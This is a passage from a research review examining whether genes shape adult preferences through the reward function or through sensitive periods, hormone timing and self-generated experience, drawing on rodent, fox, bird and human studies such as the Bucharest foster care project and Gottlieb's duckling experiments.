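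A chick's liking for a colour it has never seen can easily be described as an innate reward, so these first choices are poor evidence for a non-reward channel. Choices made after experience are more interesting. Kovach and Wilson (1983), in *Perceptual imprinting*, exposed one-day-old quail of the 18th generation to coloured or white lights, some with patterns, for 12 hours. The chicks' later choices depended on their line, on what they had seen, and on how the two interacted, so the same exposure may not affect all quail equally. Chicks that saw a colour and a pattern together learned only the colour, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts when one cue is far more noticeable.

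Selection can also change how readily birds imprint. Versace (2015), in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics*, cites a 1969 experiment on chickens as an early demonstration. Inherited differences can arise in ordinary breeding too. Versace, Fracasso and colleagues (2017), in *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, compared three Italian breeds that farmers had kept apart for at least 18 years but raised in the same way. For the first five minutes, the chicks as a whole preferred a stuffed hen to a box covered with scrambled parts of one, and the breeds did not differ clearly. Within 15 minutes, chicks of two breeds were spending more effort on the scrambled hen, while the third breed kept its original preference.

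The breeds may differ in how much they prefer novelty, or in how soon they give up on a hen that doesn't respond. Either difference could affect which object a chick is near during the sensitive period. But the experiment ended after 30 minutes, so it can't show whether the breeds would form different attachments.

### The same shock at different ages

The same pairing of events can produce opposite preferences in rat pups, depending on their age. In 2006 Stephanie Moriceau and Regina Sullivan reported experiments in which pups smelled a new odour together with a mild electric shock. Pups less than ten days old later approached the odour, while older pups avoided it.

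The difference depends on corticosterone, a stress hormone. Before about ten days of age, a shock barely raises it. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* describes how researchers reversed the outcome by raising or lowering the hormone. *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* describes how the mother's presence keeps it low.

| Pup during the pairing | Corticosterone | Later response to the odour |
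|---|---|---|
| Under 10 days, untreated | Low | Approach |
| Under 10 days, given corticosterone | High | Avoidance |
| 10 to 15 days, alone | High | Avoidance |
| 10 to 15 days, given a drug that lowers it | Low | Approach |
| 10 to 15 days, with mother | Low | Approach |

The second and fourth rows show that pups of the same age can learn either response, so general immaturity doesn't explain the difference. The hormone determines which response they learn only for a limited period. *Developmental transitions in amygdala PKC isoforms and AMPA receptor expression* reports that changing the hormone turned avoidance learning on at 8 days and off at 12, but did neither at 16. In adults, the hormone can strengthen or weaken learned fear but doesn't turn it into attraction.

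The early rule has a plausible evolutionary explanation. Mothers sometimes step on their young or drag them about, and a pup that learned to avoid its mother after one painful accident would probably starve. *A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment* notes that young pups even learn to approach odours that accompany rough treatment.

### Pleasant shock or different learning

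Did the young pups find the shock rewarding, or did they learn from it in a different way? Suppose the odour starts with a learned value of 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the shock is worth −4 to an older pup. After one pairing, the older pup values the odour at −2. A young pup could arrive at +2 by either of two routes:

- The shock is worth +4 at that age, and the usual rule applies.
- The shock is still worth −4, but the young brain learns from the size of an event and ignores whether it was good or bad. The rule is then V + a(|r| − V).

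*From circuits to behavior* describes pleasant and unpleasant events as having similar reward value for young pups, wording that matches the first explanation. But the biology it reports fits the second explanation at least as well. Learning an odour at this age relies on noradrenaline, a chemical released during arousal, in the part of the brain that first processes smells. The amygdala, which older rats need for learning this kind of fear, is not involved. Young pups also cry and pull away when shocked, so the shock seems to hurt. A direct test would let pups choose whether to receive a shock, with no odour present. If shocks are rewarding, the pups should seek them out.

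A strong shock or an illness can teach even young pups to avoid an odour, so neither rule is quite right as it stands. The first could explain this only if a shock changed from good to bad as it got stronger, and the second only if another learning circuit took over for severe events.

A better defense of the reward account is that corticosterone is part of the body's present state, just as blood sugar is, so a narrow reward function could depend on it. The rule "a mild shock is good when corticosterone is low and bad when it is high" is strange but short, and it fits every row of the table without including age. On this view, a gene that delayed the hormone's response would leave the reward function unchanged. It would change what pups came to like only by changing a bodily state that the function already depends on, as a gene that made an animal hungrier might. The results at 16 days are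 harder to explain this way, since the same hormone levels no longer have the same effect.

The early learning can also persist. *Enduring neurobehavioral effects of early life trauma* describes an experiment in which pups that had experienced the pairing during the sensitive period kept their preference for the odour and did not learn to fear it later. Ordinary learning from a shock worth −4 should have reversed the preference after a few more pairings. The persistence may reflect a non-reward channel, but the same work links the lasting effects partly to suppressed corticosterone. If early training kept the hormone low, the one-line reward rule could explain this result as well. Giving the older pups a normal dose of the hormone and repeating the pairing would help show whether the preference had become fixed or depended on low corticosterone.

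Something similar may happen in people. *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* reports that when a signal was paired with an unpleasant event, children came to prefer the signal if their mother had been present and to avoid it if they had been alone. The children were well past infancy, so the comparison with ten-day-old rats is loose.

### Bedding, company and psychedelics

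Juvenile mice come to prefer places they associate with company, and adults do not. In the test, a mouse spends time with other mice on one kind of bedding and time alone on another, then chooses between them. In 2019 Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues reported that a dose of the drug MDMA restored the preference for the social bedding in adults. The effect required oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region where prairie voles also have many of them.

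MDMA makes people and animals more sociable, so it might simply have made company more enjoyable. The group therefore tested other psychedelics. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, the researchers gave 96-day-old males one dose of psilocybin or a salt solution and tested their social learning two days later. Only the psilocybin group preferred the social bedding. LSD, ketamine and ibogaine had similar effects, while cocaine did not. The effect lasted 48 hours after ketamine, two weeks after psilocybin or MDMA, three weeks after LSD and four weeks after ibogaine, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Psychedelic Drugs Reopen ‘Critical Periods’ for Social Learning*.

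Eisenkoeck (2023), in *Psychedelics reopening windows of development in mice*, writes that treated mice found social experience more rewarding. This differs from saying that a learning period reopened, and the bedding test can't easily distinguish the two. If adults had only stopped learning, they should be indifferent to the two kinds of bedding, but The Transmitter reports that they preferred the solitary one. This suggests that company itself becomes less pleasant with age, at least for male mice in a small cage.

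Psilocybin, however, doesn't seem to make mice more interested in company in general. *Psilocybin modulates social behaviour in male and female mice*, published in May 2026, found no change in social preference one day or seven days after a dose, both within the two weeks that the learning period supposedly stays open. If the mice had found others more rewarding, they would presumably have spent more time near them. Together, the results suggest that reward changes as mice grow up, and perhaps that the drugs have a separate effect on learning.

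All of this depends on a rather noisy measure. The curve that the Johns Hopkins group used to define "open" and "closed" ages accounted for only 11% of the variation between mice. *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior*, which included the bedding test among many experiments, calls the juvenile period "putative", and that seems the right word for now. The studies also measure a choice soon after training, so they don't show that a juvenile's liking for a social place lasts into adult life, as a chick's attachment can.

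### Foxes with a longer childhood

Selection for behaviour seems to have moved a learning period in foxes. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes at a farm near Novosibirsk, choosing the animals that showed the least fear and aggression towards people. The staff limited the foxes' contact with humans so that training would not explain the results. According to Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut, 18% of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. These pups sought out people, whined for attention and licked their handlers.

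Farm foxes normally begin to fear new things at about six weeks of age. In the selected line this fear began at about nine weeks, and the rise in stress hormones that comes with growing up was also later. The selected pups thus had three more weeks to get used to people. An ordinary pup that first meets a person at seven weeks is likely to be frightened and to stay away afterwards, while a selected pup of the same age may approach and learn that the person is harmless. An inherited delay in fear could therefore change the lasting effect of the same meeting.

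It's hard to say how much of the tameness comes from this extra time. Selected foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones as adults, so they may find people less unpleasant at any age, which would be a change in reward. A good test would be to raise selected pups without people until they were ten weeks old. If they were still friendly, the longer learning period could not be the main cause.

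In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticised the broader interpretation of the experiment. Popular accounts describe wild foxes that, after selection for tameness alone, developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches like those of dogs. Lord's group traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them since the late nineteenth century, and found that some of these traits were present before Belyaev began. They also found little support for the idea that domestic animals share one package of such traits. These findings undermine the experiment as a model of how domestication started in the wild. They affect the behavioural result much less, because the tame line still diverged from unselected foxes on the same farm. However, decades of selection by fur breeders may already have acted on some of the genetic variation that affects when fear develops.

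### Foster care in Bucharest

Nobody can ethically isolate children to find a critical period, but the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in Romania studied the reverse by moving children from institutions into families. It began with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in institutions where each carer looked after many children. The researchers randomly assigned 68 to foster families, which the project recruited and supported, and 68 to the usual care. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

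When the children were 42 months old, the researchers watched how each one behaved when a caregiver left and returned. A securely attached child looks to the caregiver for comfort and calms down fairly easily.

| Group | Securely attached at 42 months |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 18% |
| Foster care | 49% |
| Never in an institution | 65% |

Because the children were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that family care improved attachment. Children who moved to foster families before age two also did better than those who moved later, which many people take as evidence of a sensitive period.

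That second finding is much weaker, because the study randomized whether a child went to a foster family but not the age of placement. Children placed later had spent longer in an institution and less time with their foster parents. At 42 months, a child placed at 12 months had been in foster care for two and a half years, while a child placed at 30 months had been there for one year. Slow learning with no critical period could produce the same pattern.

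Foster parents presumably gave more comfort and attention than institutional staff could, so almost any theory of learning predicts that foster children would become more attached to their caregivers. There would be evidence for an effect of age itself only if children who moved later remained at a disadvantage after equal time in similar families. Over-friendliness to strangers, which is common among children raised in institutions, declined more slowly in foster care than emotional withdrawal did, and this may be a sign of such an effect. These children may have missed an early chance to learn that some people matter more than others, or they may have learned in the institution that any adult was worth approaching.

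## Hormone experiments and the timing of puberty

For a few days, corticosterone determines whether a rat pup learns to approach or avoid an odour. Sex hormones may have much longer effects, because they help build the circuits they later act on. Genes influence both when these hormones rise and how much the body makes, so genes could shape what an adult wants through timing alone.

### Guinea pigs exposed to testosterone before birth

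In 1959 Charles Phoenix and colleagues injected pregnant guinea pigs with testosterone. The daughters had ordinary genitals if their mothers received a lower dose, and male-looking genitals if their mothers received a higher dose. The researchers later removed the offspring's ovaries or testes so that injections alone would control their sex hormones. Some of the adults then received oestradiol and progesterone, ovarian hormones that normally make a female arch her back when stroked, a mating posture called *lordosis*. Others received testosterone, which encourages mounting.

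| Group | Lordosis after ovarian hormones | Mounting after testosterone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary females | All | Little |
| Females, lower dose before birth | Most, but for less time | Not tested |
| Females, higher dose before birth | Very few | Much more |
| Males | Very few | Much more |

The groups behaved differently although they had received the same hormones as adults. Phoenix and colleagues concluded that early testosterone had an *organizational effect*, a lasting change to the developing brain. The adult injections had *activational effects*, which last only while the hormone is present. On this view, early hormones determine how strongly an animal will respond to later ones.

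The experiment became a classic, but Södersten (2015), in *Steinach and Young, Discoverers of the Effects of Estrogen*, found its data surprisingly thin. To check whether the effect was permanent, the researchers retested only three of the females with male-looking genitals, and none of the males. The lower-dose females were the best evidence that testosterone had changed the brain rather than the body, but by the third test they seemed to differ less from ordinary females than in the first. Hormones also affect the skin that the researchers stroked, which could explain some of the difference in response.

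Södersten describes a later experiment that reproduced the sex difference in lordosis with hormone doses like those used in 1959. The difference disappeared when the injections were timed more like the ovary's own secretions, so males could still show the posture. Södersten accepts that early testosterone organizes the brain but doubts that the change is always permanent. Lordosis in response to stroking is close to a reflex, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the animals wanted.

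### Hamsters without testosterone at puberty

A week of testosterone treatment restores mating in castrated adult hamsters but fails to produce it in juveniles, as Schulz (2007) explains in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of Male Social Behavior*. This result conflicts with what was for decades the standard view, that puberty only activates circuits that hormones organized around birth. If that view were right, a juvenile given an adult's testosterone should behave like an adult.

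Schulz, working in Cheryl Sisk's laboratory, tested whether puberty itself organizes the brain. Male hamsters go through puberty between about four and seven weeks of age. Schulz castrated six males before puberty, at 21 days, and seven after it, at 63 days. Six weeks after surgery, every male received a pellet that raised testosterone to an adult level. A week later, each spent 15 minutes with a receptive female. The males that had missed testosterone during puberty mounted and penetrated the females much less often. In other groups, neither 17 days of testosterone nor repeated sexual experience removed the deficit. When Schulz gave males ovarian hormones instead, those castrated before puberty showed more lordosis, the female mating posture, than those castrated after it.

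The effect extends beyond mating to dominance signaling, which adult male hamsters do by rubbing scent glands on their flanks against objects. Testosterone increased this marking in adults that had gone through puberty with their testes, but not in those that had gone through it without them. The second group also had more vasopressin receptors in the lateral septum, a forebrain region, whether or not they were receiving testosterone. Puberty can therefore change how many receptors a region has, and differences of this kind seem to matter for attachment in voles.

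These experiments left open whether puberty is a separate sensitive period or part of a longer one. Schulz therefore castrated males at 10 days of age and gave them 19 days of testosterone before, during or after adolescence. All of them received testosterone again as adults, shortly before a mating test. The first treatment increased mounting if given before or during adolescence, but not after. Schulz concluded that a single sensitive period lasts from around birth to young adulthood. Sisk (2018), in *How Do Pubertal Hormones Impact Brain Dynamics and Maturation?*, still describes two stages of organization, but mentions evidence for a single period of declining sensitivity. The two accounts are compatible if the brain stays sensitive throughout this period and the body's own hormones rise twice during it.

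The timing of puberty matters more when there is a single window of sensitivity to hormones. If a gene delayed puberty until that window had nearly closed, an animal could have normal adult hormone levels but respond to them unusually.

Ovarian hormones have organizing effects too. Sisk describes experiments on mice that can't make oestrogen but can respond to it. Giving females oestradiol from day 15 to day 25 increased their lordosis as adults, while giving it from day 5 to day 15 had no effect.

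### Reward that changes with age

Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's view. He thinks the innate reward function changes as people develop, with the rise in sex drive at puberty as an obvious example. A genetic programme can change the reward function with age without any learning, and genes would still be acting through reward.

Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from experiments with a scent that female hamsters produce. *Neural and endocrine mechanisms underlying adolescent maturation of social reward* (2013) reports that adult males came to prefer a place where they had encountered the scent, while juvenile males did not. Juveniles given testosterone did form the preference, and this preference depended on dopamine. The hormone seems to have made a neutral smell rewarding. This fits even a narrow reward function if testosterone, like corticosterone in rat pups, counts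 as part of the body's present state.

However, testosterone did not make the juveniles' brains respond to the scent as adults' brains do. *Adolescent brain maturation is necessary for adult-typical mesocorticolimbic responses* (2013) found that the scent increased a marker of recent activity in the reward circuits of adult males. In juveniles given testosterone, the scent reduced the marker in some regions. Juveniles may therefore find the scent rewarding for partly different reasons than adults do, or the marker may be a poor guide to reward.

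The same level of testosterone can also encourage different behaviour at different ages. In *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents*, Castaneda, Whitten and colleagues (2025) castrated male hamsters at either 14 days or 52 to 62 days of age and gave half of each group testosterone. Two weeks later, each male spent ten minutes with an opponent of the same age and weight. In a separate test, he was put in bedding that smelled of unfamiliar males. The treated juveniles and adults had similar testosterone levels, averaging 4.0 and 3.5 nanograms per millilitre of blood.

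Testosterone increased attacks only in juveniles and scent marking only in adults. Juveniles given testosterone were also more likely to dominate their opponents, perhaps because the hormone made winning more attractive. But the juveniles fought other juveniles, so their opponents' behavior could explain some of the difference in fighting between the age groups.

These results are hard to explain with a reward function that depends on present hormones but not on age. A function that also depends on age could explain them if testosterone made winning fights rewarding early in life and marking rewarding later. That function would be wide, but it could still be short. Age is also a much smaller addition than a record of everyone an animal met in infancy.

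### Equal hormones, different histories

Organizational effects are harder to explain with this reply, because they can make animals of the same age and current hormone levels behave differently. The table shows what a reward function would have to take into account to explain each kind of result.

| Comparison | Result | What reward would have to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile hamsters with and without testosterone | Only those with it come to prefer a place with the female scent | Present hormones |
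| Juvenile and adult hamsters, both with testosterone | It increases attacks in juveniles and marking in adults | Present hormones and age |
| Adult hamsters with equal testosterone, with or without it at puberty | Those without it at puberty mate and mark less | Past hormones |

Pubertal hormones may help to construct the reward function, as genes do before birth. Hamsters castrated before puberty would then have a different innate reward function from those castrated later. This explanation would preserve the claim that genes shape values through reward, but it needs evidence that the two groups find different things rewarding.

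De Lorme, Staffend-Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Pubertal Testosterone Programs Adult Behavioral Adaptations to Sexual Experience*, provide some evidence against it. They castrated male hamsters at 28 or 56 days and restored testosterone four weeks later. After another two weeks, each male met a receptive female once a week for five weeks. Sessions usually ended after a set amount of mating rather than a set time, so that both groups would get similar sexual experience. Blood tests confirmed that the two groups had similar testosterone levels. The group castrated later was older when tested, but males of the same two ages that kept their testes did not differ in mating behaviour.

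Inexperienced males often mount the wrong part of the female's body. Between the first and fifth sessions, these misdirected mounts fell from 0.49 to 0.24 a minute among males that had testosterone during puberty, and from 0.75 to 0.73 among males that did not. The groups clearly differed overall, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. Both groups started mounting equally quickly, and both became quicker with experience. De Lorme and colleagues treat this speed as a measure of sexual motivation, so males without pubertal testosterone seem to have wanted to mate as much as the others.

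The group then looked for a cause in the infralimbic cortex, a frontal region that helps to inhibit unsuitable behaviour. In this region, sexual experience increased a protein linked to lasting changes in neurons, but only in males that had testosterone during puberty. The researchers then used a virus to increase the protein in males without pubertal testosterone. These males made fewer misdirected mounts than similar males given a harmless marker gene, though the groups had only seven and ten animals. Byrnes counts the cortex as part of the learning subsystem, so pubertal testosterone seems to change how that subsystem uses experience. *Coming of age in the frontal cortex*, a review of recent rodent studies, also argues that puberty shapes the cortex as well as the regions beneath it.

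Experience also increased the protein in part of the nucleus accumbens, again only in males with testosterone at puberty. That region is part of the reward circuitry, so a difference in reward remains possible. Aiming better is also a skill rather than a value. How males settle disputes may be the closest thing to a social preference in this work. According to Sisk, two male hamsters usually fight at their first meeting and rely mainly on scent marks at later ones, but males without testosterone at puberty keep fighting at later meetings. They may prefer fighting, or they may fail to learn that scent marking can settle a dispute.

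Rats provide a better example of a change in what animals choose. Schulz cites an experiment in which adult male rats spent less time interacting in unfamiliar places, but juvenile males did not. Castration before puberty stopped the adult pattern from developing, although testosterone does not control it in adulthood. *Peri-pubertal exposure to testicular hormones organizes response to novel environments* reports that testicular hormones around puberty also made males spend less time in exposed areas. These males may have found new places more unpleasant, although the same hormones dampened their stress response, and we might expect a stronger response if new places frightened them more.

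An organizational effect can also change reward itself. Sisk describes a drug that interferes with the body's use of fat and makes male rats, but not females, eat more. Females without ovaries during puberty respond like males unless they receive oestradiol at that age. Removing the ovaries in adulthood does not make females respond like males. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily reward, the simplest explanation is that pubertal oestradiol permanently changed how much the fuel shortage caused by the drug contributes to drive.

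### Hormones and motivation in adolescents

Most human studies can't separate the lasting effects of puberty from the effects of current hormone levels. This is especially hard in cross-sectional studies, which compare different people at one time, because older adolescents usually have both higher hormone levels and more experience. In 2011 Zdeňa Op de Macks and colleagues scanned the brains of 50 people aged 10 to 16 while they gambled for money. Those with more testosterone had a stronger response to winning in the ventral striatum, a reward region that includes the nucleus accumbens, but they could also have differed from the others in many other ways.

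Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so stable differences between people affect the results less. Barbara Braams and colleagues published one in 2015 that began with 299 people aged 8 to 27 and tested 254 of them again two years later. The response of the nucleus accumbens to winning money peaked in adolescence, as did risk-taking in a game where participants inflated a virtual balloon that might burst. Changes in the brain response were correlated with changes in testosterone. This is better evidence for a hormonal effect than a comparison made at one point in time, but some other part of growing up could still have caused both changes.

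Doctors who treat delayed puberty can test cause and effect more directly. In a trial published in 1998, Jordan Finkelstein and colleagues gave patients alternating three-month courses of placebo and hormones, with testosterone for boys and oestrogen for girls. Boys reported more nocturnal emissions and more sexual touching at the higher doses. Girls reported a clear increase only in kissing and similar contact, at the highest dose. Circulating hormones therefore probably increase sexual interest, at least in boys, as Byrnes's account predicts. But the effect was modest and limited to a few behaviours, and the trial was not designed to test whether the age of treatment had lasting effects.

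Medical conditions offer a rough human version of the hamster experiments. Sisk discusses a 1982 study by Daniel Hier and William Crowley of men whose bodies made too little testosterone. Men whose deficiency began before puberty did worse on tests of spatial ability than men whose deficiency began in adulthood. The later-onset group contained only five men. The early group may also have lacked hormones in infancy, so the result can't be attributed to puberty. Spatial ability is also not a motive, so it would be more relevant here to compare what such men want after equally long treatment.

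Evidence about peers is weaker still. *The connecting brain in context*, a review of adolescent development, links pubertal hormones to social motivation and to sensitivity to reward and stress. But adolescents also gain freedom, change schools and get treated differently as their bodies mature. A girl who reaches puberty at nine may attract older friends because of how she looks, whatever the hormones do to her brain. Castaneda and colleagues suggest that their hamster results may help to explain why people who reach puberty early tend to be more aggressive, but the company early developers keep could explain at least part of the link.

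Measuring puberty is difficult too. *Associations between multi-method latent factors of puberty and brain structure* notes that puberty predicts many social and emotional outcomes better than age does, but that common measures often mix different pubertal processes. Breast development, pubic hair and hormone levels don't all progress at the same rate, so two studies of puberty may measure different things.

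### Exploring less with age

Adolescents might also differ from adults in how they learn from rewards, even if the rewards feel the same. Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley reviewed about a decade of research on this in *Reinforcement learning across development* (2019). In these studies, researchers fitted learning rules much like the one at the start of the report to the choices of children, adolescents and adults.

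The clearest pattern was that people choose the option with the higher learned value more consistently as they get older. Some studies found that learning rates increase with age, some found that they decrease, and some found no change. Nussenbaum and Hartley think these results differ partly because the best learning rate depends on the task. A high rate is useful if rewards change often, but in a stable task it makes people overreact to chance outcomes. An age difference in one experiment may therefore reflect how well people adapt to that task, rather than a general rise or fall in learning rate with age.

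A common formula for consistency gives the probability of choosing the less valued of two options:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(b × difference))

Here "difference" is the gap between the two learned values, and b sets how strongly that gap guides choice. Suppose Otto, who has only ever eaten plums, values plums at 6 and pears at 0. He would try a pear about once in 21 visits if b were 0.5, but about once in 404 if b were 1. If b rose before he had tasted a pear, he could go on eating plums for many years, although he would enjoy pears more.

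An inherited difference in when b rises could therefore affect lasting preferences without changing reward, but there is no direct evidence yet that it does. A low b might mean children explore, but it might also mean they lose concentration or forget what they have learned. Most of these studies compared people of different ages, which makes it hard to tell whether hormones, schooling or practice made older people more consistent.

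### Pregnancy and care of pups

Hormones can also make lasting changes to adult brains, so "organizational" effects can't be defined simply as those that happen early in life. Schulz mentions adult female zebra finches, which don't normally sing. Androgens such as testosterone made them sing and produced long-lasting growth in the brain regions that control song.

Hormones also change the brain during pregnancy. Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023), in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, studied a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area of mice, part of the region where deer mouse species differ in cell numbers. The onset of parental behaviour during pregnancy depended on oestradiol and progesterone acting on these neurons. Oestradiol lowered their baseline activity but made them easier to excite. Progesterone permanently rewired them,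 adding more connections from neurons that excite them and more spines, the small projections through which neurons receive signals. Afterwards, fewer of the neurons were active at once, but they responded to pups more strongly and selectively.

These changes begin before the pups arrive, so practice at caring for them can't be the original cause. But *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that experience alone can produce high levels of care, and that the hormones of motherhood make care more stable through the same circuitry. Because either experience or hormones can lead a mouse to care for pups, it is hard to tell from her behaviour how much a particular hormone contributed.

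Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, found another set of neurons that is active only in nursing mothers. Artificially stimulating these neurons made virgin females more caring. They act on a second population that both sexes use for parenting, where androgens promote aggression towards pups. So the same animals could treat a pup as something to protect or attack, depending on which hormones had acted on their circuits.

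Byrnes could easily accept these results, because the hormones may make pups more rewarding. But Ammari and colleagues also found that the neurons respond more selectively to pups, which could change a mother's attention even if contact with a pup felt no better. If the hormones do change reward, the permanent rewiring would be a lasting change to the reward function, since it remains after the hormones of pregnancy have fallen.

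## Studies of the experience that young animals generate for themselves

Young animals produce some of the experience they learn from. A duck embryo calls inside its egg and hears itself, and a newborn baby turns towards a face and so sees more of it. Genes could build such behaviour with fairly short instructions. The animal would then learn a preference or a concept from what it saw or heard, so the genome would not have to specify that preference or concept. A gene that changed the behaviour could change what the animal comes to like, even if nothing became more or less pleasant. But some of these behaviours, such as an infant's attention to faces, might themselves depend on reward.

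### Ducklings that hear themselves in the egg

A mallard mother calls her newly hatched ducklings out of the nest. Mallard ducklings hatched in an incubator approach a recording of a mallard mother rather than one of a wood duck, even though they have never heard their mother. *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) links this preference to the ducklings' own calls. Mallard ducklings respond mainly to the rate of their mother's call, about four notes a second, while wood ducklings respond to a fall in pitch. The ducklings' own calls share these features. Almost all duck embryos can produce several notes by day 24 of incubation, according to *Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks*, and mallards hatch a few days later.

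Gottlieb varied what the embryos could hear. Some developed alongside other eggs, some alone, and some alone after he had temporarily silenced them. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) reviews the results.

| Embryo | What it heard | Response to the mallard mother's call |
|---|---|---|
| With other eggs | Itself and its siblings | Recognised it 12–24 hours before hatching |
| Alone | Itself | Did not recognise it before hatching, but preferred it a day afterwards |
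| Alone and silenced | Neither | Preferred it less selectively, and did not keep the normal preference |

Surgically silencing an embryo might harm it in other ways, so Gottlieb also played recordings of embryonic calls to silenced birds. The birds developed the normal preference only if the recording included calls at about four notes a second. In Gottlieb (1982), *Development of species identification in ducklings*, calls at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second worked no better than silence. The embryos also had to hear the calls during a limited period. Neither the surgery alone nor a general need for sound can explain these results.

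Silenced ducklings also learn more easily to prefer another species' call. Gottlieb (1987) played them the call of a chicken or a wood duck and they came to prefer it, but the test did not include the mallard call. Later experiments included it, and some silenced ducklings still chose the foreign call, while ducklings that had heard their own calls resisted it. Gottlieb called this *experiential canalization*, meaning that an animal's usual experience steers it towards the usual preference and protects it from developing unusual ones.

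According to Bolhuis, even isolated, silenced duck embryos at first developed some preference for the mallard call before they had heard anything, but without the embryonic call this preference became less specific and did not last. Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026), in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, write that silencing eliminated the preference, but Bolhuis's narrower account seems more accurate. Genes therefore seem to build a rough preference, which the duckling's own voice then sharpens and maintains.

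A difference in experience alone isn't evidence against the reward account, but here the experience comes from the embryo's own behaviour. A mutation that slowed the embryo's calls to two notes a second should have much the same effect as Gottlieb's slow recordings, without changing the reward function. Researchers could test this directly by breeding such ducks. They would also need to follow the birds beyond the first days after hatching, because an early preference may not last into adulthood.

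### Lehrman's objection to "innate"

The ducklings show a problem with the *deprivation experiment*, the traditional way of identifying instincts. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology, the study of animal behaviour, relied on this test. The researcher raises an animal without any chance to learn a behaviour and then checks whether it appears. By this test, the incubator ducklings' preference for the mallard call is innate, although it depends partly on what they heard in the egg.

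The psychologist Daniel Lehrman had objected to this kind of inference in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) explains his view that a deprivation experiment could show only that an animal did not need the particular experience the researcher had removed. The animal still has other experiences, including those from its own body. One of Lehrman's examples came from the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos through windows in their eggs. Chicks peck soon after hatching without practice, but long before that the heartbeat moves the embryo's head up and down, and later the bill opens and closes as the head nods. Kuo's observations don't prove that pecking depends on these movements. Gottlieb's experiments are stronger evidence for Lehrman's point because removing the experience changed the outcome.

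By 1963 Tinbergen agreed that a deprivation experiment can show only which part of the environment had no influence on a behaviour. Lorenz instead changed his definition of "innate", arguing in 1965 that no behaviour is innate in itself, but that the *information* that fits it to the environment can be. A person gets calluses where their skin rubs, but an ostrich hatches with calluses in the places that will later press against the ground, so natural selection must have supplied that information in advance. *How not to identify innate behaviors* recounts Lorenz's warning that when a behaviour fails to appear in a deprivation experiment, the researcher may have removed "building stones" that the animal needs for normal development, rather than anything it learns from.

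On Lorenz's revised view, one could call the duckling's preference innate, because selection gave the embryo a call that resembles its mother's. Lehrman's objection would still apply, because calling the preference innate leaves out the step in which the embryo hears itself. That step matters for how genes shape values, because a genetic change that affected it could alter the preference.

The hormone experiments involve a similar hidden step. Celia Moore found that testosterone leads male rat pups to produce urine that encourages their mother to lick them. Male pups also lie on their backs more and release more urine after licking, which attracts more licking. Grossi and colleagues explain that this licking contributes to the males' sexual behaviour as adults. So some of what looks like testosterone directly organising the brain may depend on how the pup affects its mother.

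### Chicks whose calls bring an answer

Gottlieb's embryos heard their own voices, but young birds also call to others and hear a reply. *Stimulus Contingency and the Malleability of Species-Typical Auditory Preferences in Northern Bobwhite* (Harshaw, Tourgeman and Lickliter, 2008) reports a test of whether it matters that the chick causes the reply. Bobwhite quail chicks normally prefer a bobwhite mother's call to a Japanese quail's. For five minutes, some day-old chicks heard the Japanese quail's call each time they gave a contact call. Other chicks each heard a recording with the same timing as one of these sessions, regardless of what they did. A day later, every chick could approach either the bobwhite call or the Japanese quail call.

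| Training with the Japanese quail's call | Preferred bobwhite | Preferred Japanese quail | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Call answered the chick | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Same timing, but not in answer to the chick | 18 | 8 | 5 |

The call removed the chicks' usual preference only if it came in response to their own calls. Training for eight or ten minutes was no more effective than training for five. But when the response came after a varying number of their calls, the chicks went on to prefer the Japanese quail. In earlier studies with bobwhite calls, chicks formed a preference for one mother's call in five minutes if it came in response to their own calls, but took 240 to 480 minutes if they heard it passively.

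The effect of an unpredictable schedule looks like reward learning, since unpredictable rewards also make rats press levers persistently. Perhaps chicks find an answer pleasant and learn to value its source. But a chick that has just called may also be listening more closely, so its calling may improve learning by directing its attention. Both explanations fit the results in the table. An experiment could separate them by playing the foreign call when chicks were equally alert but had not called. If they still learned quickly, they would not need the answer as a reward.

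Bolhuis describes the same difficulty in chicks. Those that heard a sound while looking at a rotating red box learned to prefer the sound more strongly than those without the box, but the box might have rewarded them, aroused them or improved their attention. *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings* (Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik, 2021) describes imprinting as learning that "lacks explicit reinforcement". Nobody feeds the bird for learning, but there could still be an internal reward.

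### Newborn babies and faces

Newborn humans can't approach what interests them, but they can follow it with their eyes and heads. In a typical test, a researcher slowly moves a face-like pattern past a baby and compares how far the baby follows it with how far the baby follows a scrambled version. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that babies favour patterns with two dark eyes above a mouth within minutes of birth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also favour these patterns.

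In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed an influential two-part explanation. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes the first part, Conspec, as a crude face detector below the cortex that turns the newborn towards faces. The second, Conlern, is a learning system in the cortex that gradually becomes expert at recognising faces because Conspec keeps turning the infant towards them. On this account, the genome would need to specify a rough pattern of dark patches but not what any particular person looks like.

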